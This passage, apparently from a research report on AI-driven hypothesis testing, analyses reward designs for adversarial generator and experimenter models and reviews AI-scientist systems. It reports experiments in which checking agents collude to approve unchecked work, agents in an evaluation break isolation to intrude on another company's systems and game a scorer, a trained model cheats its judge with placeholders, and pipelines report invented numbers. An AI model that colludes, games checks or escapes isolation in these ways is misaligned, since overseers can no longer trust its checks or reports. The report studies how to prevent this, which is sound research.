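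Probability can help if the assumptions are recorded beforehand. Suppose everyone agrees that a bag of fertiliser has a 10% chance of being spoiled, and that seedlings given spoiled fertiliser have only a 10% chance of recovering, whatever the cause of their problem. The table shows how the probability of each combination of cause and fertiliser condition changes as the evidence comes in.

| Cause and state of the bag | Before | After one failed bed | After four failed beds, same bag |
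|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, good bag | 45% | 8% | 0.01% |
| Nitrogen, spoiled bag | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Phosphorus, good bag | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| Phosphorus, spoiled bag | 5% | 8% | 9% |

After one failure, the nitrogen hypothesis has a probability of about 17%. Repeating the test averages out random noise but can't remove a fault that every repetition shares, so three more failures with the same bag lower the probability only to 9%. Further beds would barely change it, because a spoiled bag would explain all the failures. A program that ignored the possibility of a spoiled bag would have put the probability below 0.02%.

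Using a different bag for each bed would be better. If the bags spoil independently, four failures lower the probability of the nitrogen hypothesis to about 0.2%. Independent evidence of this kind makes an argument stable in prover-estimator debate.

Another option is to test the excuse that the fertiliser was spoiled. Someone grows seedlings in sand that contains every nutrient except nitrogen, then adds fertiliser from the suspect bag. Good fertiliser should revive them nine times in ten, and spoiled fertiliser one time in ten. If the seedlings recover, the probability of the nitrogen hypothesis falls from 9% to about 1%. If they don't, it rises to 33%, so an experimenter with a good excuse gets credit for it.

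The sand test also has auxiliary assumptions, such as that nobody overwatered the pots. In principle, the two models could debate these forever. A practical rule is that before the test, each side lists the auxiliary assumptions it might blame, with probabilities. An excuse offered afterwards would be treated like any other patched hypothesis. Somebody still has to decide when checking another assumption is no longer worth the money.

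### What measurement settles and what it leaves to a judge

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is much more believable when the lie is a prediction, because the opponent only has to get someone to test it. The opponent doesn't have to be persuasive or even identify what is wrong.

Measurement also makes obfuscated arguments much less effective. Suppose the experimenter defends its prediction with a derivation of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody can find the mistake. If the mistake makes the prediction false, the seedlings will probably fail to recover anyway. But to learn why the prediction failed, researchers have to search the 1,000 steps and the auxiliary assumptions for the one that was wrong, and the experimenter can point to whichever is hardest to check. So passing a severe test gives researchers more reason to trust a prediction than to trust the explanation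 behind it.

The conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified matter less when a program reads the result, because the program doesn't have to recognise a good argument, but they still matter for whoever rules on excuses. An experiment also doesn't remove the freedom that Holland and colleagues describe, since a generator can still choose among equally strong rivals for its own reasons.

Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Much of science has the same problem. No feasible test separates a mimic from the favoured hypothesis, and some past events have left no usable traces. Other tests are possible but unacceptable. For example, a safety team can't give a model a real opportunity to cause a disaster to see whether it takes it. Experiments also can't decide whether saving the seedbed is worth the cost, or whether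 the generator has overlooked a rival.

On questions like these, a person or a model has to judge the arguments, with all the weaknesses seen in the debate experiments. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. They also warn that if this is too easy, a debater could win every time by arguing that nobody can know anything for certain.

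## Training experiments on collusion between models that check each other

Argument cannot change an experiment's result, but the result bears only on the hypotheses that the two models bring to it. Two models that are meant to check each other *collude* when they behave in a way that benefits both and makes the check fail, whether or not they intend it. In the two-model scheme, the generator would propose rival hypotheses that are easy to refute, the experimenter would choose tests that refute them, and both would receive a reward. Even if every measurement were accurate, the record would show a hypothesis defeating a series of rivals, none of which seriously challenged it.

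No published training run seems to have tested for collusion between an experimenter and a rival generator. The evidence comes from the arithmetic of the rewards, older work on game-playing programs, and 2026 experiments on language-model agents that check each other's work.

### When throwing the match pays

Under a strict zero-sum reward, no change in behaviour can raise both models' rewards.

A shared bonus can change that. In the seedling example, the general-purpose fertiliser test was worth 0.05 bits against phosphorus and 0.53 bits against a strawman. Suppose the designers want the project to reach conclusions, so they give both models a bonus b whenever a test has a clear result.

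| Rival proposed | Experimenter's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Strawman | 0.53 + b | −0.53 + b |

The experimenter scores higher with the strawman whatever the bonus, b. The generator scores higher with it when −0.53 + b is greater than −0.05, which means any bonus above 0.48. With a bonus of 0.6, the generator scores 0.07 by losing on purpose with the strawman and −0.05 by competing.

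An admissibility rule doesn't solve this. It would exclude road noise, but bad drainage fits the existing data and is worth 0.40 bits to the experimenter. If that also counts as a clear result, a bonus of 0.35 is enough to make losing on purpose worthwhile, because the generator gives up less by losing. It is also hard to limit the bonus to good contests. Testing phosphorus with nitrogen alone also earns 0.53 bits, so a program that checks only the score can't distinguish a well-chosen test from a deliberate loss.

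Repeated play can lower the bonus needed to make collusion worthwhile. Suppose the rules let either model win, as the survival reward does, and give the bonus for a clear result in either direction. The generator could lose 0.53 in one round and the experimenter could lose 0.53 in the next by making a forecast that is almost sure to fail. The losses cancel, so each model averages the bonus, b, per round. Honest play earns them 0.05 and −0.05, so any bonus above 0.05 makes taking turns better for both. The models could learn this only if they remember earlier rounds or if training credits them with rewards from several rounds at once.

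Sharing weights, the learned parameters of a neural network, can also restore the motive to collude. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes that most self-play systems start both players from the same pretrained model, and its two players share weights throughout. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model plays both sides of a minimax game, with a special prompt for the challenger. If training credited such a model with the sum of the two rewards, the opposed parts would cancel. A hard contest would earn zero and a thrown match would earn 2b, so any bonus would favour collusion. Crediting each role only with its own reward brings back the 0.48 threshold, although an update meant for one role can still change the other.

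Designers may also drop the zero-sum reward to stop the generator from proposing rivals that are too hard to learn from. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes two problems that can arise when a challenger earns the most for problems that a solver gets right at a target rate. A challenger with enough freedom can write problems that are solved at that rate whatever the solver does. It can also keep to a narrow range of tasks until the solver stops improving, and still earn the maximum reward. Similarly, a generator rewarded for rivals that the experimenter beats half the time could propose contests that the experimenter has an even chance of winning whatever it does.

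### Opponents that stop improving

Opposed rewards don't guarantee progress. In 1998 Ficici and Pollack wrote about *mediocre stable states*, in which two populations that evolve against each other settle into a balance well short of good play. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites their work when describing the danger that both sides stop innovating.

Around the same time, Blair and Pollack called such outcomes collusion in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, although the programs had no intentions and were not offered a bonus. They listed three forms: players that draw every game, players that keep to one narrow style, and players that take turns giving each other easy wins.

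They explain the narrow style as a feedback loop. Suppose a game has two regions, X and Y. A player that is good at X does better by steering games into X, and so gets more practice at X. An opponent can break the loop by becoming good at X too, which makes steering there less rewarding. But if both players steer games into X, each gives the other more reason to specialise in it, and neither learns to play Y. An experimenter and a generator could get stuck in the same way, arguing over ever finer distinctions about which soil nutrient is missing while neither considers drainage.

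Blair and Pollack give backgammon as an example of a game that avoids the problem. They trained a small neural network by playing it against slightly altered copies of itself and moving it 5% of the way towards any copy that won enough games. After 100,000 generations it won 40% of its games against a strong public program, which is surprising for such a crude method. They credit the game more than the algorithm, because backgammon has no draws and the dice can reverse a lead so often that no player can reliably hand over a win. While the two sides' pieces are still in contact, a player's chance of winning usually stays between 15% and 85%.

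This is a conjecture, since they didn't run the same method on a game without those features. Noise in real experiments might discourage collusion in the same way, but probably not by much. If a lack of nitrogen is the real cause, the strawman hypothesis still predicts the wrong result nine times in ten.

### Agents that approve unchecked work

The clearest experiments with language models concern two agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed the game in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, and Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used it to train agents out of the problem. Two agents play ten episodes, each with the same steps:

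1. Each agent does its own task, such as checking a piece of code for bugs, and a program logs every tool it uses.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the complete log.
4. The program reports whether each verdict matched the truth, and gives both agents 10 points for every verdict that did.
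5. Each agent writes a private note about the episode and keeps it for later ones.

A log is usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages can hold only about 1,000, so the agents never receive the complete log. To follow the rule, they must therefore reject each other's work. They did so at first, but in 93.6% of runs across ten models, they came to accept it without the log.

Luo and colleagues show that the feedback encourages this. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, then without the log, accepting earns an average of 10p points for the verdict and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. The model they trained solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that obeys the rule therefore gets feedback after most episodes that its verdict was wrong.

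An obvious repair is to punish the acceptance of faulty work. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it isn't, while rejecting earns −1 and 1 respectively. Accepting without evidence still pays whenever

λ < (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

The penalty λ therefore has to be larger when the agents are more competent. It must exceed about 11 when p is 0.87, 36 when p is 0.95 and 196 when p is 0.99.

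The same reasoning applies to an experimenter. If its favoured hypotheses are right 87% of the time, they will usually be right even if it has tested them only against weak rivals. Rewarding the experimenter for being right therefore gives it little reason to look for strong ones.

### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. If it hasn't, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work is correct, so rejecting is now better for every value of p. An agent can't do best by rejecting everything, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it.

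The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 192 runs of six episodes each and tested it on ten unfamiliar sequences of ten episodes each. The agents saw the original misleading feedback throughout, and only the training signal changed.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept without the log (share of episodes) | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| One agent accepts without the log (share of verdicts) | 72.5% | 5.5% |
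| Agents solve their own tasks | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Agent accepts once the complete log has arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The last row comes from runs in which the messages could carry the log, and it shows that the agents didn't simply learn to reject. Their private notes help explain the change. After negative feedback on a rejection, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and 72% of those notes led it to accept without the log in the next episode. The trained model wrote such notes 32% of the time and acted on 9% of them.

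The drop in collusion is too large to be due to chance, even with only ten test sequences. It is less certain how far the result generalises, because the whole experiment took place in one game. The trained model kept to the rule when Luo and colleagues reworded it or changed the message limit. But in the runs where the log could be sent, it still accepted work without a complete verbatim copy of the log in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. About 64% of those acceptances were less careless than they look, because the log had arrived complete but reformatted, or at least 90% complete.

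The prediction that competence makes collusion worse has mixed support. On the same ten sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of the ten original models and colluded in 82% of episodes, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the fewest and colluded in 85%.

When Luo and colleagues rewarded only the calls involved in checking, the agents also became worse at their own tasks. After four updates, they solved 80.8% of them, compared with 86.7% when training also rewarded the task work. If an experimenter and a generator share weights, training one could likewise alter the other.

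The approval game differs from rival generation in three ways. Its two agents receive exactly the same points, so their interests aren't opposed. Their verdicts are opinions rather than experimental results. And the collusion developed through notes and feedback within a run, without any training. These experiments therefore don't show that a zero-sum pair would collude, but they do show how easily checking can break down when feedback is based on the conclusion and not the evidence.

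PROVE's remedy is also harder to apply to rival hypotheses. A program can check whether a log has arrived by comparing text, but it can't check that way whether a rival was the strongest available. The nearest equivalent would be to give the experimenter no reward for refuting a rival until an independent search has failed to find a stronger one.

### Talk without action

People watching for collusion might start by reading the models' messages to each other. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared agents' messages with their actions in cooperative jobs such as dividing up software tasks. They gave two members of each team a private channel, without suggesting how to use it, and compared the results with those from the same team using only a public channel.

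The researchers measured each agent's actions by its *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair has an advantage if its average regret is lower than its teammates'. A separate language model scored the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the conversation score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. Nakamura and colleagues report that the advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. They then ran one model, GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times and found a significant advantage, but they had picked it because its first results were high. The set-up also can't separate the effect of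 privacy from that of having an extra channel.

Suspicious talk was therefore a poor guide to what the agents did. It would be a worse guide for an experimenter and a generator, because training alone could lead them to settle into easy contests without discussing it. A better check would be to run a generator with more resources on the same problems. Like measuring regret, this would compare what a model did with what it could have done.

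### Removing the motive

The most direct remedy is to remove the shared bonus for clear results. But then the experimenter gets almost no reward for honest work when no feasible test can separate the experimenter's favoured hypothesis from the strongest rival. A small reward for correctly reporting "unresolved" would help, provided the generator doesn't share it.

Agents given impossible tasks seem especially likely to find a way around a check. Luo and colleagues recount that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The research group METR found that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that had no solution.

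In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what agents do once they are able to follow the rule. Cahyono used a version of the approval game with two message rounds and, after pairs of agents had twice accepted each other's work without the log, changed one thing at a time. When the messages could carry complete logs, the agents read them and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Other changes were less reliable. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

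| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and agents receive a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models may therefore keep colluding out of habit after the designers withdraw a bonus that encouraged it. Cahyono's rates could overstate how persistent the habit is, because the experiment included only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. In the two-model scheme, the habit would be in the models' weights instead of their notes, so clearing their memory wouldn't remove it. The designers would have to retrain the models or return to earlier versions.

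#### Payment by real outcomes

The survival reward increases the penalty for losing on purpose. If the favoured hypothesis is right, a strawman that gives recovery a probability of 0.1 loses an average of 2.54 bits on the fertiliser test, while the phosphorus hypothesis loses 0.17. The shared bonus would have to exceed 2.37 bits to offset the difference, about five times the threshold under the closeness reward.

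Rewarding models for outcomes may not be enough without a check on what enters training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied a proposer that writes short programs and a solver that predicts their output. Training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design tested unless a gate checked the proposed material by executing it. When the solver's reward came from an internal signal, giving the proposer access to the true answers sped up the collapse. This suggests it would be risky to reward the generator based on experimental results while the experimenter still scores itself.

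An admissibility check could screen rival hypotheses before they enter the contest. *Search Self-play* (2025) does something similar for search questions. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's success falls, but the solver must be able to answer the question when given the relevant documents. Admissibility should likewise be a requirement for entry, because giving both models a bonus for each valid contest would add another shared reward.

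#### Separate models and fresh opponents

Training the generator separately, with its own weights, prevents updates for one role from affecting the other, but it doesn't remove a shared incentive. Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a new agent built on a different model and left the rewards in place. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

Newcomers built on the same model did no better. With GPT-6-Luna agents, collusion returned in 15 of 30 runs when one agent was experienced, compared with 2 of 15 when both were new. With Gemini agents, it returned in 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek agents resumed colluding in every run in both conditions. When the rewards had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, but its experienced partner still accepted it in 56% to 99% of verdicts, depending on the model.

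In all of Cahyono's same-model replacements, the newcomer began by rejecting, so replacing a partner before it has time to adapt might keep the check working. PROVE offers a more lasting version of this, which pairs a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of verdicts, while the untrained agent did so in 69%. An experimenter could similarly face generators that have never trained against it. If one of them regularly finds much stronger rivals than the usual generator does, the usual generator is either weak or losing on purpose, and the designers have reason to replace it either way.

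#### Planted rivals

Researchers can discourage the generator from throwing matches by penalizing it for missing planted rivals, which are true explanations that the researchers already know. With the same shared bonus of 0.6, a thrown match gives the generator 0.12 bits more than an honest one. If 5% of rounds contain a planted rival and the generator can't tell which, the penalty for missing one must exceed 0.12 ÷ 0.05, or 2.4 bits. That assumes an honest generator would find every planted rival. If it would find only half, honesty avoids only half of the penalties, so each must exceed 4.8 bits.

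As in the approval game, the designers have to adjust the penalty to match numbers that change during training. A generator that learns to recognise planted problems could also compete on those and deliberately lose on the rest. Planted rivals are therefore more useful for testing whether a generator is trying than for outweighing a bonus that the designers could remove.

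## Working AI-scientist systems: what their critics and tournaments do

Several AI systems that propose hypotheses to scientists already include agents that criticise or rank those hypotheses. In most, the critic is a language model following instructions, and none seems to train a model to generate rival hypotheses. Their results therefore show what criticism adds when the critic isn't rewarded for finding a strong rival. To compare these systems with the two-model scheme, we can ask whether any agent gains by finding a better rival explanation, whether that rival must fit the data, and whether an experiment decides between it and the original hypothesis.

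### Co-Scientist's agents

Google's Co-Scientist first appeared in a preprint in February 2025 and then in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language, and it returns ranked hypotheses and a research proposal. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes six agents, all versions of the Gemini model, and a supervisor that plans their work:

- The *generation agent* proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature and data.
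- The *proximity agent* groups similar hypotheses so that the search doesn't keep returning to one idea, much as a diversity archive does.
- The *reflection agent* acts as a peer reviewer and checks each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
- The *ranking agent* runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs, sometimes with a simulated debate.
- The *evolution agent* refines and combines the hypotheses at the top of the ranking.
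- The *meta-review agent* looks for lessons in the debates, passes them to the other agents and writes the final proposal.

The reflection agent comes closest to an opponent. It compares claims with papers and databases, and most of the system's computation goes into such checks. But it only looks for faults and doesn't propose rival explanations. The generation agent produces alternatives, but nothing directs it towards the one that a planned experiment wouldn't rule out.

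Many entries in the tournament are not rivals in this report's sense. For example, two drugs proposed for leukaemia compete for a place in the ranking, but both may work, and a good result for one is not evidence against the other.

### One match in the tournament

The tournament uses *Elo ratings*, which chess players use to estimate each other's strength. Before hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the program calculates A's expected score:

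expected score of A = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)]

After the match, it updates A's rating:

new rating of A = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Co-Scientist starts each new hypothesis at 1,200. The examples below use K = 32, a common value in chess.

Suppose the nitrogen hypothesis has a rating of 1,300 when the generation agent adds the phosphorus hypothesis at 1,200. Nitrogen's expected score is 0.64. If the ranking agent picks phosphorus, nitrogen loses 20.5 points and drops to 1,279.5, while phosphorus rises to 1,220.5. If it picks nitrogen, nitrogen gains 11.5 points and phosphorus loses 11.5.

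The match is zero-sum, like the contest in the two-model scheme, but points go to the hypotheses, not to the agents that propose them. The agent that proposed phosphorus gets no reward and is not trained to find more rivals like it. A language model picks the winner by reading arguments, so rhetoric can sway the result.

Elo offers some protection against strawmen. If nitrogen, at 1,300, beats a hypothesis that has fallen to 900, it gains only 2.9 points. But every new hypothesis starts at 1,200, however bad it is, so nitrogen would gain 11.5 points by beating road noise in road noise's first match. A rating also doesn't show whether a serious rival was missing from the tournament.

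### Rising ratings and true hypotheses

Google's researchers tracked the tournament across 203 research goals and found that the top ratings rose as the system used more computation. The system's own judge determined those ratings, so the rise doesn't show that the hypotheses were true.

The top rating would rise somewhat even if the hypotheses did not improve. If the judge decided every match by coin toss, luck alone would spread the ratings out. After many matches, the top rating would be about 1,280 among ten equally good hypotheses and about 1,335 among 100. A system can therefore raise its top rating just by adding more hypotheses.

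The researchers also checked the ratings against a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is evidence that the judge's choices aren't random, but only for questions with a known answer. A judge may recognise a correct answer to an exam question more easily than a correct explanation that nobody has tested.

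Specialists then rated proposals for 11 research goals. They gave Co-Scientist's proposals an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, higher than those of three ordinary language models. They also ranked the four systems from best to worst, and Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so with only 11 goals this preference could easily be chance. The novelty and impact scores also reflect how the proposals looked before anyone tested them.

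The laboratory results are better evidence of whether the hypotheses are true. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory at concentrations doctors could plausibly use. It also proposed new targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs acting on some of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown pieces of liver tissue. Nature Asia's press release *人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence", 2026) reports the researchers' caution that the leukaemia treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

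These successes alone don't show that the tournament chose well. A laboratory would also have to test some low-rated proposals and find that they fail more often.

A third case concerned how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. A research group had found the mechanism but not published it, and Co-Scientist proposed the same one. This resembles a planted-rival test, but it is a single case, and the group's earlier publications contained part of the answer.

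### Robin: feeding results into the next proposal

FutureHouse, a research organisation, built Robin, which appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Co-Scientist. Robin's agents read the literature and propose a mechanism to target and drugs to test. People do the laboratory work. Another agent, Finch, then analyses the data, and Robin uses the results in its next round of proposals.

*Robin* (2025) reports a search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The Robin system suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to engulf waste (phagocytosis). In the first round of tests, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK increased phagocytosis. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the most potent compound tested was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor already in clinical use. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and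 colleagues, 2026) reports further validation in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue.

In Robin, experiments rather than arguments decide which drug works best, but they don't establish why it works. Robin proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells, and according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, this pointed to a gene called ABCA1 as a possible part of the mechanism. A rival generator would have looked for other explanations that predict the same readings. For example, the drug might make particles stick to the outside of the cells, and the instrument might count them as engulfed. Someone could then choose a test to distinguish the two explanations.

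Finch combines the conclusions of several independent analyses of the same data, but combining them can't correct an error they all share. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions from the raw data, which is a stronger check. Finch still depended heavily on prompts written by specialists, so its success was partly due to them.

Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and Co-Scientist's published results used Gemini 2.0. All three models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so newer versions of these systems may do better. But the same design would still not reward a stronger model for finding a rival hypothesis.

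### ARIA's system: several hypotheses at once

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder, built a system called Albert to see whether models can discover rules they could not have memorised. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth.

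An agent called the Explorer makes initial observations. The Theorist then offers several hypotheses, some riskier than others, each with an experiment. The Director picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and the Technician runs the experiment without changing the plan. The loop continues until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

This is close to Chamberlin's advice to develop several explanations at once. But the Theorist writes all of them, so its blind spots affect every list. It isn't rewarded for supplying hypotheses that are hard to tell apart, and the Director isn't instructed to consider the hypothesis that would survive the planned test.

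In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) say they separated the roles partly to find the cause of a failure. A bad theory might come from poor hypotheses, a poor choice of experiment, careless execution or information lost when an agent summarised old logs. Separating the roles would also be useful in a rival contest, because a weak rival and a weak test can produce the same reassuring result.

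GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world, which makes an unreliable system look better than it is. A model with a 30% chance of solving a world completely in one run has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three.

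Language models graded the submitted theories, and people checked many of the grades. The graders knew the hidden rules, so they had a firmer basis for grading than a judge of hypotheses whose truth is unknown. But the score did not penalise wrong rules. A system that couldn't decide between two explanations could submit both and get full credit for the true one, without running the experiment that would distinguish them. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge the problem and want to penalise false claims in future versions.

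Albert's results can't show how much proposing several hypotheses per round helped, because no test compared this with proposing one. On a simulated problem of mixing 40 compounds into an alloy, letting Albert write code or remember strategies from earlier runs brought surprisingly little consistent improvement. In early runs, some agents looked for old logs containing earlier attempts, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another.

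### Taking the debate out of AutoResearchClaw

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing a system's critics. The system, also called AutoResearchClaw, takes a machine-learning topic, runs experiments as computer code and writes a paper. It holds two debates. Before the experiments, an Innovator proposes bold hypotheses, a Pragmatist considers whether they are feasible, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses and *confounds*, other factors that could produce the same result. After the experiments, an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist argue about what the results show. Another agent combines the views from each debate into a single document.

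The researchers ran the system on ten topics, removing one component at a time. They ran each version three times per topic and kept the best paper. Papers are scored for quality from 1 to 10 and need at least a 5 for acceptance.

| Version | Topics with a finished paper | Average quality | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| No debate | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| No repair of failed experiments | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
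| No lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| No check on reported numbers | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |

Removing debate reduced quality the most, by 1.37 points (p = 0.003). The researchers removed all six debating roles together, so the result doesn't show how much the Contrarian contributed. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the Pragmatist, which filters out infeasible ideas and is unrelated to rival explanations. Debate also uses extra computation, and a fairer comparison would give a single agent the same amount to revise its work.

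Repeated attempts seem to matter about as much as debate. In a separate experiment on the same ten topics, single runs of the complete system averaged 4.03 over the eight valid papers. Keeping the best of three runs raised the average to 5.62, a slightly larger gain than debate gave.

The last row of the table shows that removing the check on reported numbers raised acceptances from three to five, but a manual inspection found that three of the five papers contained values that no experiment had produced. Papers with invented results can therefore score well on quality. AutoResearchClaw's other main benchmark grades the experiments instead of the finished papers, using a language model with a detailed rubric as the judge.

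On one topic, the debates didn't prevent a failed experiment. The system was meant to compare methods of cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training. All eight methods gave identical results, so the experiment could not favour any of them. A reward for separating hypotheses would have given it zero, but the numbers were genuine and passed the check, and the system wrote its paper. When a person told it to make sure the methods could produce different outcomes, it ran a more useful comparison.

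### Taking the critic out of a reward

A critic can also help decide the reward during training. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. Each training question was paired with a published paper that answered it. A committee of language models compared the proposed idea with that paper and gave a reward of 1 if the central method matched and 0 otherwise.

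The model found ways to cheat earlier judges. In the strangest case, it wrote a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the published answer, supplied the missing idea in its reasoning, compared that idea with the paper and awarded the point.

The researchers tested possible committees on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. They began with four roles: a Moderator, an Analyst who breaks each idea into its parts, a Critic who attacks the Analyst's reasoning, and an Evaluator who decides. *Precision* is the share of accepted ideas that matched the paper, and *recall* is the share of matching ideas that the committee accepted. The last two columns are estimates from the published rates, which imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas matched.

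| Committee | Precision | Recall | Matching ideas accepted | Other ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one decision | 0.85 | 0.49 | 27 | 5 |
| Four roles without the Critic | 0.897 | 0.322 | 18 | 2 |
| Four roles plus another Analyst and Critic | 0.924 | 0.200 | 11 | 1 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.300 | 17 | 0 |

Removing the Analyst reduced precision to 0.780, a larger drop than removing the Critic caused. Adding another Analyst and Critic raised precision but lowered recall, because the committee rejected too readily. Salimi and colleagues eventually dropped the Critic and let two Analysts examine each other's reasoning.

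These committees differ little. The version without a Critic wrongly accepted an estimated two ideas, and the enlarged committee about one. Even perfect precision on about 17 acceptances would be compatible with a true error rate as high as one in six. The researchers had also tried more than 50 prompts on the same 177 ideas, so the winner probably does better on those ideas than it would on new ones.

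They accept low recall because rewarding a bad idea teaches the model to cheat, whereas missing a good one only slows learning. A judge that decides which rivals are admissible can't accept low recall as easily, because if it rejects 70% of the rivals that deserve consideration, the favoured hypothesis will seem safer than it is.

The reward also does not favour strong rivals. The model earns it for reproducing an idea from a published paper, and a better idea that differs from the paper earns nothing. In the final evaluation, specialists rated ideas for 30 open questions. The trained model scored 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and the untrained one 2.83, although the trained model had selected its idea from ten attempts. Nobody tested the ideas, so better scores here, as with InfAL and HypoForge, mean that human or AI readers liked the proposals more.

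### Rivals from outside: an audit of Kosmos

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, supplied the missing rivals themselves. They examined three hypotheses that Kosmos, an AI scientist released in 2025, had produced about radiation. For each one, their rival was that the genes Kosmos had picked fit the hypothesis no better than random genes would. They tested this with *null simulations*, which repeat an analysis many times with randomly chosen genes and count how often those genes fit as well. This rival is similar to the "no effect" hypothesis that Bao and colleagues found models rarely propose.

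| Kosmos's hypothesis | Result with Kosmos's genes | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation | Correlation of −0.40 across four cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts which genes radiation turns down | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts which genes radiation turns up | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
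| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Ranked patients' risk correctly 61.3% of the time | 1.66% |

OGT and CDO1 were parts of one hypothesis, so its result was mixed. The prostate result was ambiguous because the twelve genes ranked patients well, but 37% of random gene sets were linked to at least as large a difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the twelve genes may mainly reflect how fast cells divide, as many other gene sets would.

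The audit shows how effective a simple rival hypothesis can be. Kosmos had presented the DNA-repair result as an interesting discovery, but random genes matched it three times out of four. However, two of the verdicts need qualifying.

Nusrat and Nusrat call the DNA-repair hypothesis refuted, but they showed only that the evidence Kosmos offered for it was worthless. With only four cell lines, even a perfect match in their order would happen by chance about 8% of the time in a two-sided test. The hypothesis could not have passed at the usual 5% level, so its failure is only weak evidence against it.

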